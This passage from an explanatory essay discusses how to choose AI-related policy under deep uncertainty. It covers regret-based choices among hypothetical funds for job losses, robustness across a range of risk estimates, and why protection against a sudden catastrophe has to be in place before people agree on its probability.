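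A serious weakness of using regret is that one extreme opinion can decide the result. If a single adviser were certain that the job losses would happen, the expandable fund's largest regret would rise to $34 billion, and the government would choose the large fund instead. The government therefore has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include, and a Bayesian could fairly say that this reintroduces probabilities indirectly.

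Deep uncertainty also doesn't matter to every decision. The small fund is cheapest as long as the chance is below 28%, so if the advisers' forecasts ran from 5% to 25%, the government could choose it without settling their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader added that if forecasts are so unreliable, the two cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both points are fair, and a government can address the first by testing each policy at both ends of the range.

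The expandable fund works only if the government notices the job losses in time to expand it. Sarma and colleagues think policies for workers can respond to observed changes in employment and productivity, while safety measures should respond to changes in AI capabilities. Waiting for harm before acting is reasonable when the harm builds gradually and people can repair it. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity may give no clear warning, so protection against it has to be in place before people can agree on its probability.
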